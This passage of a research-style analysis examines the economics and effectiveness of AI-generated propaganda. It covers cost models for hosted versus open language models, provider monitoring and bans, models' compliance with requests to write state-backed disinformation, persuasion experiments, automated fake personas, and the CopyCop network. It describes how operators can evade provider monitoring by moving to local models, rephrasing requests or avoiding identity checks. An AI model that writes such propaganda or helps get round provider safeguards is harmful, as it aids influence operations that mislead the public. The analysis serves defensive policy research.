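CSET suggests that a detection rate of roughly 1% may be enough to drive propagandists to open models. With the cost model's parameters at their midpoints, the rate would need to be that high only if the hosted model were about twice as reliable as the open one. If the gap in reliability were narrow, a much lower detection rate would be enough. Driving propagandists to open models may not be a success, however, because they can run those models on machines that nobody can monitor.

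### Results across the full ranges

The midpoints are convenient for following the arithmetic, but Musser reports averages over the random draws, with intervals that contain 95% of them.

| Result | At the midpoints | Musser's average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable share at which a model beats hired writers | 19% | 25% | 12% to 51% |
| Saving on ten million posts if 75% are usable | $2.7 million | $3 million | $430,000 to $9.4 million |
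| Detection rate that removes this saving, with no open model | 3% | 4% | 0.9% to 12% |
| Outputs after which $600 of fine-tuning pays off | 88,000 | 130,000 | 38,000 to 420,000 |
| Outputs after which training from scratch pays off | 370 million | 410 million | 82 million to 1.1 billion |

The averages are higher because the model divides by several of its terms, and low values of those terms raise the average more than high values lower it. For example, if checking is ten times as fast as writing, it costs a tenth as much, and if it is twice as fast, it costs half as much. Those two costs average 30% of the cost of writing, while the midpoint speed of six times gives 17%.

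The 25% break-even is the most robust of these findings. A worker can discard three out of four outputs and still produce text at lower cost than a colleague who writes everything by hand. The break-even depends mainly on α and hardly at all on wages. Even at the top of the interval, only about half of a model's outputs have to be usable.

One figure in the paper is probably too high. For an open model at 70% and a hosted one at 75%, the sensitivity analysis estimates that monitoring can add up to $740,000 to the cost of the campaign, with an interval from $44,000 to $3.0 million. The formula in the paper's own appendix gives $67,000 at the midpoints and about $96,000 on average over the ranges. Even with the highest wage, the slowest workers and the most expensive model, it gives only about $930,000, so the $3.0 million upper bound can't come from it. Elsewhere in the paper, Musser puts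 the added cost for a wider gap, with an open model that is 10% worse, at under $250,000, which agrees with the formula. The error doesn't threaten the argument, since correcting it makes monitoring look weaker.

The fine-tuning result compares a hosted model with an open one that writes equally well. Musser assumes a detection rate of 0.1% and a fine-tuning cost of $600, which is what the Stanford team spent on its version of LLaMA. Each output from the hosted model then carries an expected penalty of 0.7 cents. At the midpoints of the parameter ranges, an operator who fine-tunes the open model instead recovers the $600 after 88,000 outputs. A network of 100 accounts that each post ten times a day would reach that number in about three months.

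Small campaigns have less reason to switch to an open model. For 10,000 posts, the $600 of preparation is large compared with a hosted bill of $944. If the hosted model is usable 75% of the time and the open one 70%, the provider would have to close the operator's accounts nearly a hundred times before switching saved money. A small operator who knowingly stays on a monitored service may have calculated that it is cheaper.

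Governments have little reason to train their own propaganda model. Musser priced such a model at $4.6 million, an outside estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, and assumed that all of its outputs would be usable, compared with 85% for a fine-tuned open model. The improvement saves a little over a cent per post, so recovering the training cost takes hundreds of millions of posts. By one estimate, the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, but large numbers of officials write them alongside their main jobs, and no single office would receive the savings. A government that trained its own model would also risk someone publishing a better open model before it broke even, which would have happened every year since 2023.

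Training a model makes more financial sense if no human has to check its output. Musser calculates that a $4.6 million model that worked by itself would pay off after only 10.7 million posts, compared with hiring writers. That comparison matters little in practice now, because an operator who trusted a model to post unchecked could download one instead of training it.

### Weak points in the inputs

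The wage figures come from a handful of press reports. In 2014 and 2015 the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company whose staff posted about the 2016 US election under false names, advertised jobs at 40,000 roubles a month. That was between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour, depending on the exchange rate and the hours. Another report from 2014 implies that the agency's staff wrote five or six tweets an hour. In 2022 a reporter from the Russian news site Fontanka got a job offer from a group called Cyber Front Z, which paid $1.41 to $2.78 an hour for 200 comments a shift.

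Musser draws the wage and the writing speed independently, which mixes two very different workplaces. A tweet from the Internet Research Agency cost between 46 cents and $1.91, and a comment from Cyber Front Z cost between 6 and 14 cents. The midpoint of 36 cents falls outside both ranges. Ten million posts would have cost the first employer at least $4.6 million and the second at most $1.4 million. The widely cited saving of $3 million is therefore too low for the first employer and exceeds the second's total cost.

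This problem affects the detection rates less than the dollar figures. The penalty for a ban is measured in paid hours, so if wages double, the saving from using a model and the cost of losing an account both double, and the detection rate at which the operator gives up hardly changes. Better wage data would still help. A likely source is the leaked files of the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor behind a campaign of fake news sites that copied real newspapers. The Psychological Defence Research Institute's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025) draws on these files.

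Hired writers may also be the wrong comparison, because some operators can buy ready-made comments instead. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) cites an earlier study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical post, or roughly five cents each. That is about half the cost of a post in the example with a hosted model and a human checker, and it includes an account to post from. Such comments are presumably short and generic. An operator who only wants a post to look popular can buy them and doesn't need a language model, but one who wants varied, plausible opinions has to pay for some kind of writing. Musser mentions a similar case in which many of the tweets in the Egyptian and Saudi data were automated quotations from the Quran, which no model could have made cheaper to produce.

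The estimate of α, the speed of checking, comes from studies of programmers who accept or reject a model's code suggestions. In one study Musser used, programmers accepted 25% of the suggestions and became 6% more productive, which implies an α of about 4.3. Whether propagandists check tweets at a similar speed is unknown. α and p also trade off, since a worker who edits more carefully makes more outputs usable but gets through fewer.

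For longer texts, a human checker would cost far more than the model. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, compared the cost of producing ten news articles a day for a month. A Chinese content firm would charge about $4,500. Google's hosted Gemini model would cost $0.30, and Meta's open Llama 3 70B would cost $9 on a rented machine. On a computer the operator already owns, the cost could be close to zero. These figures exclude the cost of checking the articles. If an editor on Musser's midpoint wage spent ten minutes on each, that would add about $270 a month, thirty times the price of the rented machine. The $8.70 difference between the hosted model and the rented open one is too small to affect anybody's choice.

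Text is a small part of what a large operation spends. Musser acknowledges that maintaining a network of accounts often costs more than filling it with content. Registering the accounts is cheap. According to the University of Cambridge, the text-message check for a new account on X costs about ten cents on the grey market, so checks for 100,000 accounts would cost about $10,000. Some of that money is wasted. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked only 21% of the time. Accounts also need followers and a believable history, and the operator has to replace any accounts the platform removes.

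Even the whole cost of text may be a negligible part of a state's budget for influence operations. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites leaked documents which suggest that Russia spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on digital influence operations. If the budget is $200 million, the $2.7 million saved by using a model is 1.4% of it, and the $67,000 of that saving that monitoring can remove is about 0.03%. These amounts would matter more to a private firm or a small political group.

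Finally, propagandists may not be trying to minimise cost. Musser points out that Russian operations made little use of faked video for years after the technology existed, probably because it was awkward to use. In 2023 networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's stock refusal message, so their operators had evidently picked the most convenient tool and weren't reading its output. An office whose budget depends on its headcount has a reason to avoid labour-saving software. Contractors have more reason to cut costs, and public contracts suggest that governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020.

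Some operators may pay more for legal cover. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which real people publish machine-written messages from their own accounts. Recruiting these people costs more than running bots, but the organiser can present the result as ordinary campaigning and so has less to hide from a model provider.

Habit and convenience make monitoring more effective. If propagandists are slow to change tools, a ban can set them back by much more than an hour's work, and Musser suggests that a failed first attempt may put some people off language models entirely. The $67,000 limit assumes that operators track their costs and switch as soon as doing so saves money, which is reasonable for a commercial contractor but less so for a government department.

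### Changes since 2023

Running a model has become cheaper, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes the marginal cost of convincing malicious text as negligible. In Musser's model, this has a limited effect because the operator still has to pay a worker to check the outputs. Setting IC to zero lowers the cost of the hosted campaign from $944,000 to $810,000, and the most that monitoring can add falls from $67,000 to $58,000.

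Automating that worker's job would matter far more. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that small local models already put fully automated production within reach. If software does all the checking, α becomes enormous and only the running cost is left. Ten million posts then cost about $133,000 with the hosted model at the old price of a cent per output. A slightly better model saves little when text is this cheap, so monitoring can add only about $9,500 before the operator switches to an open model. A ban every 9,600 outputs would be enough to cause the switch.

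The usable share has changed in a way that the 2023 paper treats as a side case. In an experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, GPT-3 met 80 of 102 requests for disinformation tweets (78%), so 75% looks like a sensible assumption for that period. When Williams and colleagues tested 13 models with requests for false claims about British elections and politicians, only three refused more than a tenth of the requests in any set. Two of those three, Llama 2 and Gemma, were open-weight, so hosted models had no clear lead in refusing.

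By July 2026, Quelle and colleagues had asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting claims that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets were spreading. They counted an answer as compliant if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse. Anthropic's Claude models complied with 9% to 13% of requests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models with 45% to 54%. Among the open-weight models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick complied with 67%, Google's Gemma 4 31B with 78%, and three small models from Mistral with 88% to 91%.

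If those rates are used for p, the open model is cheaper even if the hosted models are not monitored. Ten million posts would cost $1.44 million with GPT-5.6 Luna, at 49%, and $0.90 million with Gemma 4, which fits on a single 32-gigabyte graphics card in four-bit form. With Claude Sonnet 5, at 10%, they would cost $7.1 million, almost twice as much as hired writers. Refusal training has made the best-known hosted models poor value for this work, so a propagandist who minimises cost would avoid them even with no risk of being banned.

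That comparison exaggerates the gap, partly because a refusal takes a second to recognise, much less than a bad post takes to read, and so costs less than the formula assumes. The researchers also used only four fixed wordings, while an operator can keep trying others. GPT-5.6 Sol softened the claim in another 35% of its answers, and some of those posts might be good enough to use. Requests that look harmless also succeed far more often. The GPT-5.6 models complied with 95% to 97% of requests for posts about uncontroversial political facts, and plenty of propaganda consists of true statements chosen for effect.

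Compliance also doesn't guarantee quality. The small Mistral models added invented details to the claim in 62% to 67% of their answers. Some propagandists would welcome the additions, but one whose message is fixed, or whose client has approved the wording, would have to cut them or discard the post. The usable share for these models is therefore lower than 90%, but GPT-5.6 would be cheaper only if that share fell below about half.

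Preparing an open model used to cost $600 and require some expertise. Instruction-following models are now free to download, so for an operator who already has a suitable computer, the fixed cost (FC) is mostly an afternoon's labor. This mainly affects small campaigns, for which the fixed cost was the main reason to stay with a hosted service. An operator who first has to buy a $2,500 graphics card would still need to generate about 366,000 outputs to recover that expense, assuming the open and hosted models write equally well and the provider detects 0.1% of outputs.

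Identity checks raise the penalty P. Phone verification adds little, since the University of Cambridge found that text-message verification for a US account costs 26 cents on average, less than 4% of the $6.84 that a ban already costs. Official documents are harder to replace. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a user must submit an original, physical government ID, sometimes with a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check. If a provider bans a verified account, the operator needs another person with a government ID to verify a new one.

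Suppose that each ban costs the operator $100. Without an open model, the provider could then remove the whole advantage of its service by catching about one output in 500, a far more plausible target than the one in 34 required at the old penalty. With the open model at 70%, the operator leaves the service once bans reach one in 20,000 outputs, and the campaign still costs at most $67,000 more.

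Both companies also apply the checks selectively. OpenAI requires them only for certain products, features and models, and a customer who fails keeps their existing access. Anthropic is introducing them for "a few use cases". Since short political posts don't need the most advanced model, a propagandist could often avoid the check by using an older one. Stricter checks would most affect people who lack the computer or the patience to run a model themselves, because they would have to write the posts by hand.

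## Experiments on persuasion and automated personas with small models

In Musser's cost model, a post is usable if a worker would publish it, whether or not readers would believe it. But cheap text is of little use to a propagandist if it doesn't persuade readers, and it isn't really cheap if a person has to check every post. Researchers have measured how machine-written text affects opinions in surveys of more than 100,000 people. Even GPT-3 could shift the opinions readers reported, and small open models do so about as well as much larger hosted ones. The evidence that a small model can run a set of fake personas without supervision is weaker, and the effects on opinion are much smaller outside surveys.

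### GPT-3 against real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. The team took six English articles, 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico, and another that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. The team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with the main point of each article, plus some unrelated propaganda as a guide to style, and had it write three articles on each topic. They discarded only drafts that were much too long or too short.

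In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took part in a survey covering six topics. Each person read articles on two of the topics and said how far they agreed with the main claim for each of the six. Their answers on the four topics they had not read about served as the comparison.

| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
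| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with better-written instructions and the best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original propaganda. Most of the gap came from two of GPT-3's 18 articles that never made the intended claim, and without them the difference is no longer statistically significant. The original propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, and GPT-3 did better when the researchers gave it corrected examples and a well-written statement of the claim.

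The last row of the table overstates what a human editor can add. The researchers chose the best article on each topic by how many respondents it had persuaded, and a propagandist would not have that survey data. Some of these articles probably also scored highest by luck. An editor who reads the drafts and removes the ones that miss the point can expect about 46%, which is close to the professionals' result.

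The professionally written articles set a low standard. Only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy and 52.4% thought them well written, and GPT-3 did at least as well on both measures. The topics also made persuasion easier than it would be on an issue like abortion, because few Americans have a settled opinion about Saudi funding for a border wall. Respondents gave their opinions moments after reading an article, so some of the 19 points may come from people repeating what they had just read. The researchers rightly told everyone at the end that the articles were propaganda, but this meant they could not check later whether the effect had lasted.

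Williams and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitale and others in which 697 people in five countries could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real Twitter users. The participants were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets written by GPT-3 (average score 0.89) than false tweets written by humans (0.92).

These results come from a 2020 model that open models have since overtaken, so an operator with a home computer can expect text at least this persuasive. The main gain is probably in volume, because propagandists could already write persuasive articles, only more slowly. *Generative propaganda* reports that DC Weekly, a website in a state-backed disinformation campaign, published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI tools.

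### Single messages from small and large models

Hosted models would still have an important advantage if they wrote much more persuasive propaganda than a model that runs at home. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 25,982 Americans in April and May 2024. Participants read one message of about 200 words on one of ten policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college, while a control group read nothing. The messages came from the leading hosted models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and from 22 open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, the team fine-tuned every open model on the same 10,000 general-purpose examples. They also included human-written messages that had worked well in an earlier study.

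A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. (These points describe how far the average answer moved, so they are not comparable with the percentages in the GPT-3 experiment, which count people who agreed.) Bigger models did better, but with diminishing returns. In the analysis that the team had planned in advance, the effect E grows with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters N:

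$$E = a + 1.26 \ln N$$

Each doubling in size therefore adds about 0.9 points, whether the model grows from one billion parameters to two or from 100 billion to 200 billion. A curve that flattens even faster fits the data better. It implies that a model with three trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by less than a point.

Two small open models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 2 13B, were about as persuasive as the two hosted models, though with only 30 messages from each model, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three points. No model significantly outperformed the human writers. The formula suggests a larger gap of 4.7 points between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion, which was the team's deliberately low guess at the size of the hosted models. The small model would still have a measurable effect with a gap of that size.

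Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for why larger models did better. The messages' length, reading ease, vocabulary, and moral and emotional language did not predict persuasiveness. A score out of three did, with one point each for being legible, staying on the topic and arguing for the right side. Models that averaged two or less persuaded nobody. Once the team adjusted for this score, a model's size no longer had a significant effect. They caution that their experiment was not designed to establish causes, since larger models may differ in other ways they did not measure.

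If the explanation is right, a larger model raises the share of usable posts but does not make the usable ones more persuasive. That would fit the cost model, because an operator with a small model could make up most of the difference by discarding more drafts. Small models also follow instructions much better than in 2024, which has probably reduced the number of failed drafts.

### Conversations

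In a conversation, unlike in a single post, a model can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

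A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. In a follow-up a month later with participants in the GPT-4o experiment, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Training affected persuasiveness more than size did. In the experiments, using ten times as much computing power for a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

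The most relevant result for local use concerns Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the second experiment. After ordinary training for conversation, it moved opinions by about 6 points. The team tried two ways to make Llama models more persuasive. Fine-tuning them on some 9,000 persuasive conversations had no significant effect. It worked better to add a second model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, Llama drafted at least twelve replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted score. This raised the small model's effect to about 9 points, at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

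Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on hosted models. The experiment only partly supports this. The small Llama model could run on a home computer, but the team scored its drafts with a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, where OpenAI could look for misuse. An open model might score replies equally well, but the team did not test one.

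The scoring model also learned from 56,283 conversations with paid participants. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of one such conversation at $2.39 on Prolific, the recruitment site both teams used. At that rate, a similar collection would cost about $135,000, more than 200 times the $600 Musser allowed for fine-tuning. A government could afford this, but a small operator would probably use the ordinary version of Llama, which already achieves about two thirds of the effect.

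The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the participant's background and views, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

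Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. The team used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. They had first compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts reduced its accuracy from 78% to 62%. Selecting the most persuasive replies reduced the accuracy of the Llama models by only 2.2 points, but about three in ten of Llama 3.1 8B's claims were already wrong without that selection.

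Lying does not seem to make these models more persuasive. When the researchers told a much larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The errors look like a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible, and each error gives opponents and fact-checkers something to expose. Small models' poor recall of facts is therefore a handicap in a long argument, where the model has to supply the evidence itself.

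### Eight personas on home hardware

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the topics and recruited the readers. An unattended network of fake accounts would also need a model that can stay in character while it argues with strangers. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, tested this in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, using only hardware that an individual could buy.

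The experiment used four small models. Three were open-weight, with 24 to 30 billion parameters, from Google, Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser. Each model played eight personas that combined a political position with a manner, such as a sarcastic and aggressive far-right user or an empathetic moderate. The material came from 180 threads on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For each thread, every persona wrote one reply to the original post and one to the comment that the poster had found most convincing, which produced 11,520 texts across the four models.

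Alibaba's model, Qwen3-30B, scored each reply for how well its style, tone and political stance matched the persona, and no person read the replies for the experiment. Every model averaged between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5. The choice of persona affected the scores much more than the choice of model, so an operator would gain little by looking for the best small model.

None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, so the true refusal rate under the same conditions is very likely below 0.03%. A heated reply in an online debate is ordinary political speech, so there is little reason for a model to refuse to write one. Quelle and colleagues tested whether models would repeat specific claims from state propaganda, which gave clearer grounds for refusal.

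The personas became more partisan when they had a counter-argument to answer. Olejnik measured this with a combined score:

$$\text{ideology} = 0.6A + 0.3I + 0.1M$$

A measures how well the reply's content fits the persona's politics, and I measures how forcefully the reply expresses them, both from 1 to 5. M is 1 if the reply contains typical signals of that position, such as appeals to national identity for the far right, and 0 otherwise. The models' averages rose from 3.4–3.7 in replies to the original post to 3.9–4.1 in replies to the winning comment. Among the far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies that counted as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model.

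The scoring formula favours extreme personas, which weakens Olejnik's inference that the most polarised voices are the easiest to automate. Because the formula rewards intensity, a moderate persona that sounds moderate can't reach the top of the scale. A moderate's reply that fits its politics perfectly, has an intensity of 2 and includes the expected signals scores 3.0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 3.7. An equally faithful reply from an extremist, with an intensity of 5, scores 4.6.

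The use of an AI judge is a more general problem. The judge was given the persona each reply was supposed to match, so it might have scored a crude caricature highly even if human readers would have found it fake. The judge, Qwen3-30B, was also one of the four models tested, but it did not favour its own replies, which received its lowest average score for staying in character. Without human readers, the experiment can't show whether anyone would have taken the personas for real people, let alone agreed with them.

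Olejnik also did not post any of the replies, so the experiment did not test whether the personas could register accounts, get past moderators or respond to people who answered them. Each text was a separate response to a thread, so the models did not have to keep details such as a persona's job or home town consistent over time. Olejnik asked for about 300 characters, but only 3% to 25% of replies to the original posts, depending on the model, came within a fifth of that length. An operator posting to a site with a strict character limit would need software to catch any that were too long. The experiment therefore supports his claim that small models can mass-produce political replies in a given voice, but it demonstrates only part of an automated influence operation.

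Olejnik suggests that the personas' consistency could also reveal that they are automated. His personas expressed much the same politics in the same manner in thread after thread, whereas real people have off days and change the subject. A platform could look for accounts that are too consistent. This test would work whichever model wrote the posts, even if every post were unique.

It is unclear whether detecting automated personas by their consistency would work, because Olejnik did not measure how consistent real users are. Party activists and single-issue campaigners also repeat themselves, and a detector that flagged them would be of little use. The method might also miss the more dangerous personas. One far-right persona, instructed to be empathetic and analytical, varied far more from thread to thread than the others, and a careful propagandist would presumably choose that one.

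### A simulated campaign

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) automated a whole influence campaign inside a simulated social network. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B played 10,000 ordinary users, 1,000 covert operators who posted among them, and a manager who reviewed the campaign's progress and sent the operators private guidance. The campaign went through ten phases, from studying the audience and devising messages to posting, amplifying and adapting them. They also ran a version with 100,000 users and 10,000 operators to check that the system worked at that scale.

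They ran two campaigns. One was meant to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other to reduce trust in public institutions. For each, they compared 13 simulations that included the operators with 13 otherwise identical ones that did not. On a scale from 0 to 10, the operators shifted trust in Russia by 0.13 points, support for eating insects by 0.13 and trust in institutions by 0.34, all in the intended direction.

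These numbers depend on a formula that the researchers wrote. When a simulated user saw a relevant post, a model judged it, and the user's opinion then changed by

$$\Delta = p \cdot \tau \cdot u \cdot r \cdot \lambda \cdot d \cdot \gamma$$

Here p is how persuasive the judge found the post, τ is the user's trust in its source, u is how easily the user changes their mind, and r is a weight that falls each time the user sees the same post again. d is the direction of the argument, and γ is the judge's confidence. The researchers set the remaining term, λ, in advance as a rate for each opinion. Doubling λ would have doubled each change and made the campaign look roughly twice as effective.

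The simulation measured whether operators could reach users with their posts, and it assumed that posts change users' opinions. Olejnik and colleagues write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness". They built the system so that defenders could rehearse campaigns and trace how a message spreads.

Even the figures for reach are hard to apply to a real platform. One account in eleven belonged to the campaign, and about half of the ordinary users interacted with an operator. No real network comes near that density on a large platform, where moderators also remove accounts. The comparison is also of limited use for judging marginal risk because its baseline had no operators. It isolates the effect of adding 1,000 propagandists, but it doesn't show whether AI operators do better than hired writers or simple bots would.

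The simulation shows that a single open model can fill every role in a campaign, from planning to posting to assessing results, without a hosted model. The researchers used data-centre processors because they had to simulate the audience as well as the operators. A real campaign would not need to simulate the audience, because it would post to the platform's real users.

### From surveys to the field

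Chen and colleagues describe persuasion as two steps, in which a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Surveys measure only acceptance, because participants are paid to see the message. On a social network, most users never come across a given post, and many of those who do scroll past it.

In surveys of about 10,400 Americans, a chat with one of Anthropic's Claude models was roughly as persuasive as a campaign video. The researchers then looked for people who would start such a chat on their own, using advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for talking to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

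To estimate how much weaker persuasion is outside surveys, the team asked 12 academics and campaign professionals about video advertisements that viewers can't skip. Their median answer was that the real effect would be 14% of the survey effect, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%, which suggests that nobody knows the true figure.

Suppose 1,000 people read one of GPT-3's propaganda articles. If the survey result held, roughly 190 more of them would agree with its claim than if they had not read it. At 14% of that effect, the number falls to 27, and at 1% it falls to two. Under the same assumptions, the original human-written articles would persuade about 230, 32 or two people, so it makes very little difference whether GPT-3 or a person writes the article. Even these figures may be too high for an influence operation, because readers can close an article from an unknown website at any time,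 while viewers can't close the videos that the experts had in mind.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. They assumed that videos would have only 1% of their survey effect in the field and that chatbots would keep all of it, a deliberate choice to avoid underestimating the threat from AI. With the experts' median of 14%, the cost per persuaded voter falls to about $7 for video. If chatbots lose as much of their effect, their cost rises to between $340 and $530. The true figure for chatbots is probably lower than that, because people who choose to chat may be more receptive than people who have to sit through an advertisement, but chatbots no longer appear cheaper than video.

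The best direct comparison of AI persuasion in a survey and in daily life is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026). The researchers recruited 3,160 Americans to use a chatbot service they had built, which ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 and the hosted model Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It didn't tell them it was doing this, and it argued only when the subject came up naturally. Other participants used a normal chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

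Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers normally vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, that would mean a swing of about 1 percentage point from the covert persuasion and 21 from the open conversation.

Lack of exposure explains only part of this tenfold difference. Participants rarely raised topics that let the chatbot introduce its arguments, and after five weeks only a third had encountered them. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never encountered the arguments. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated effect on people who received the argument doubled to 0.068, but the open conversation was still about five times as effective. It also covered the subject at much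 greater length, with a median of 212 words compared with 54 when the chatbot slipped it into a conversation about something else.

Although the chatbot was subtle, people in the covert group were also more likely to say that it seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

An assistant that people use every week has their attention and some of their trust, and participants in this experiment had to hold at least ten conversations a week to get paid. A network of fake accounts on social media starts with neither attention nor trust. But people don't find it odd when a stranger online brings up politics, so fake accounts can argue at length and as often as their operators want. The difficulty is getting people to read the arguments, and a better model helps little with that.

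Velez and colleagues note that a small average shift like the one they found could decide a close election, though an operation would have to reach a large part of the electorate to produce it. Persuasion can also affect behaviour as well as survey answers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, including signing real petitions. In this study too, researchers had arranged for participants to talk to a model.

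By contrast, Olejnik cites an anonymous 2025 report of a field experiment in which AI-written comments on ChangeMyView changed people's minds more often than human ones did, especially when the AI tailored them to the reader. The setting was unusually favourable because people who post on that forum ask strangers to argue with them and read the replies closely. A propagandist elsewhere has to find an audience first.

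## CopyCop, a Russian network that moved to its own Llama models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, is the best-documented influence operation to have used local models. It first used OpenAI's models, then moved in 2024 to its own server, where it very likely runs uncensored versions of Meta's Llama. Some of its stories have reached millions of people, so one can ask how much the machine-written text contributed to their reach.

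The American security company Recorded Future named the network CopyCop. Microsoft and most journalists call it Storm-1516. Recorded Future first studied the network's websites, and in June 2024 it noted only that one of the sites' videos resembled Storm-1516's work. The company now treats the two as one network, so figures for Storm-1516's reach cover videos and social media posts as well as articles.

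John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow in 2016, very likely runs the websites. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute founded by the far-right ideologue Alexander Dugin, directs and subsidises his work, according to an October 2024 Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal. The investigation also reported that the institute's deputy director is an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, working there under a false name.

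### DC Weekly before and after AI

Dougan's best-known site, DC Weekly, posed as a Washington news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and swapped in its own name. On 20 September the wording became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles other outlets had published that day. One article from that day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The version number is doubtful, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-3.5 Turbo and models often output the wrong name for themselves.

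*Generative propaganda*, the peer-reviewed study of DC Weekly, covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its earlier, busier months. The researchers did not use the two months just before the switch as the baseline because the site had slowed down then, which would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time.

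The operators also used a model to choose what to publish. Leftover text shows that the model scored articles for importance and explained each score. A Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax authority received a score of 75.

To measure the range of subjects, the researchers had software sort the text into 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

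Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i, so an article on a single topic scores zero. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the study describes it as almost double. This shows that the average article mixed more topics, but not that the site as a whole covered more of them. A second analysis found that articles mentioned guns and crime much more often in October than in June, even after adjusting for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators had also changed their sources, mostly to Fox News and Russian state media, and may simply have copied the new sources' choice of topics.

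The study then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Both sets persuaded readers. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

DC Weekly's older articles were other people's journalism, so the survey shows that rewriting such work with a language model did not spoil it. The model saved the site very little on writing, because the site had been stealing its text, whereas Musser's cost model assumes paid writers. The model did let the site translate Russian articles, give mainstream ones a hostile slant and change the wording so that a search engine would not lead back to the original.

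### Nineteen thousand articles and few readers

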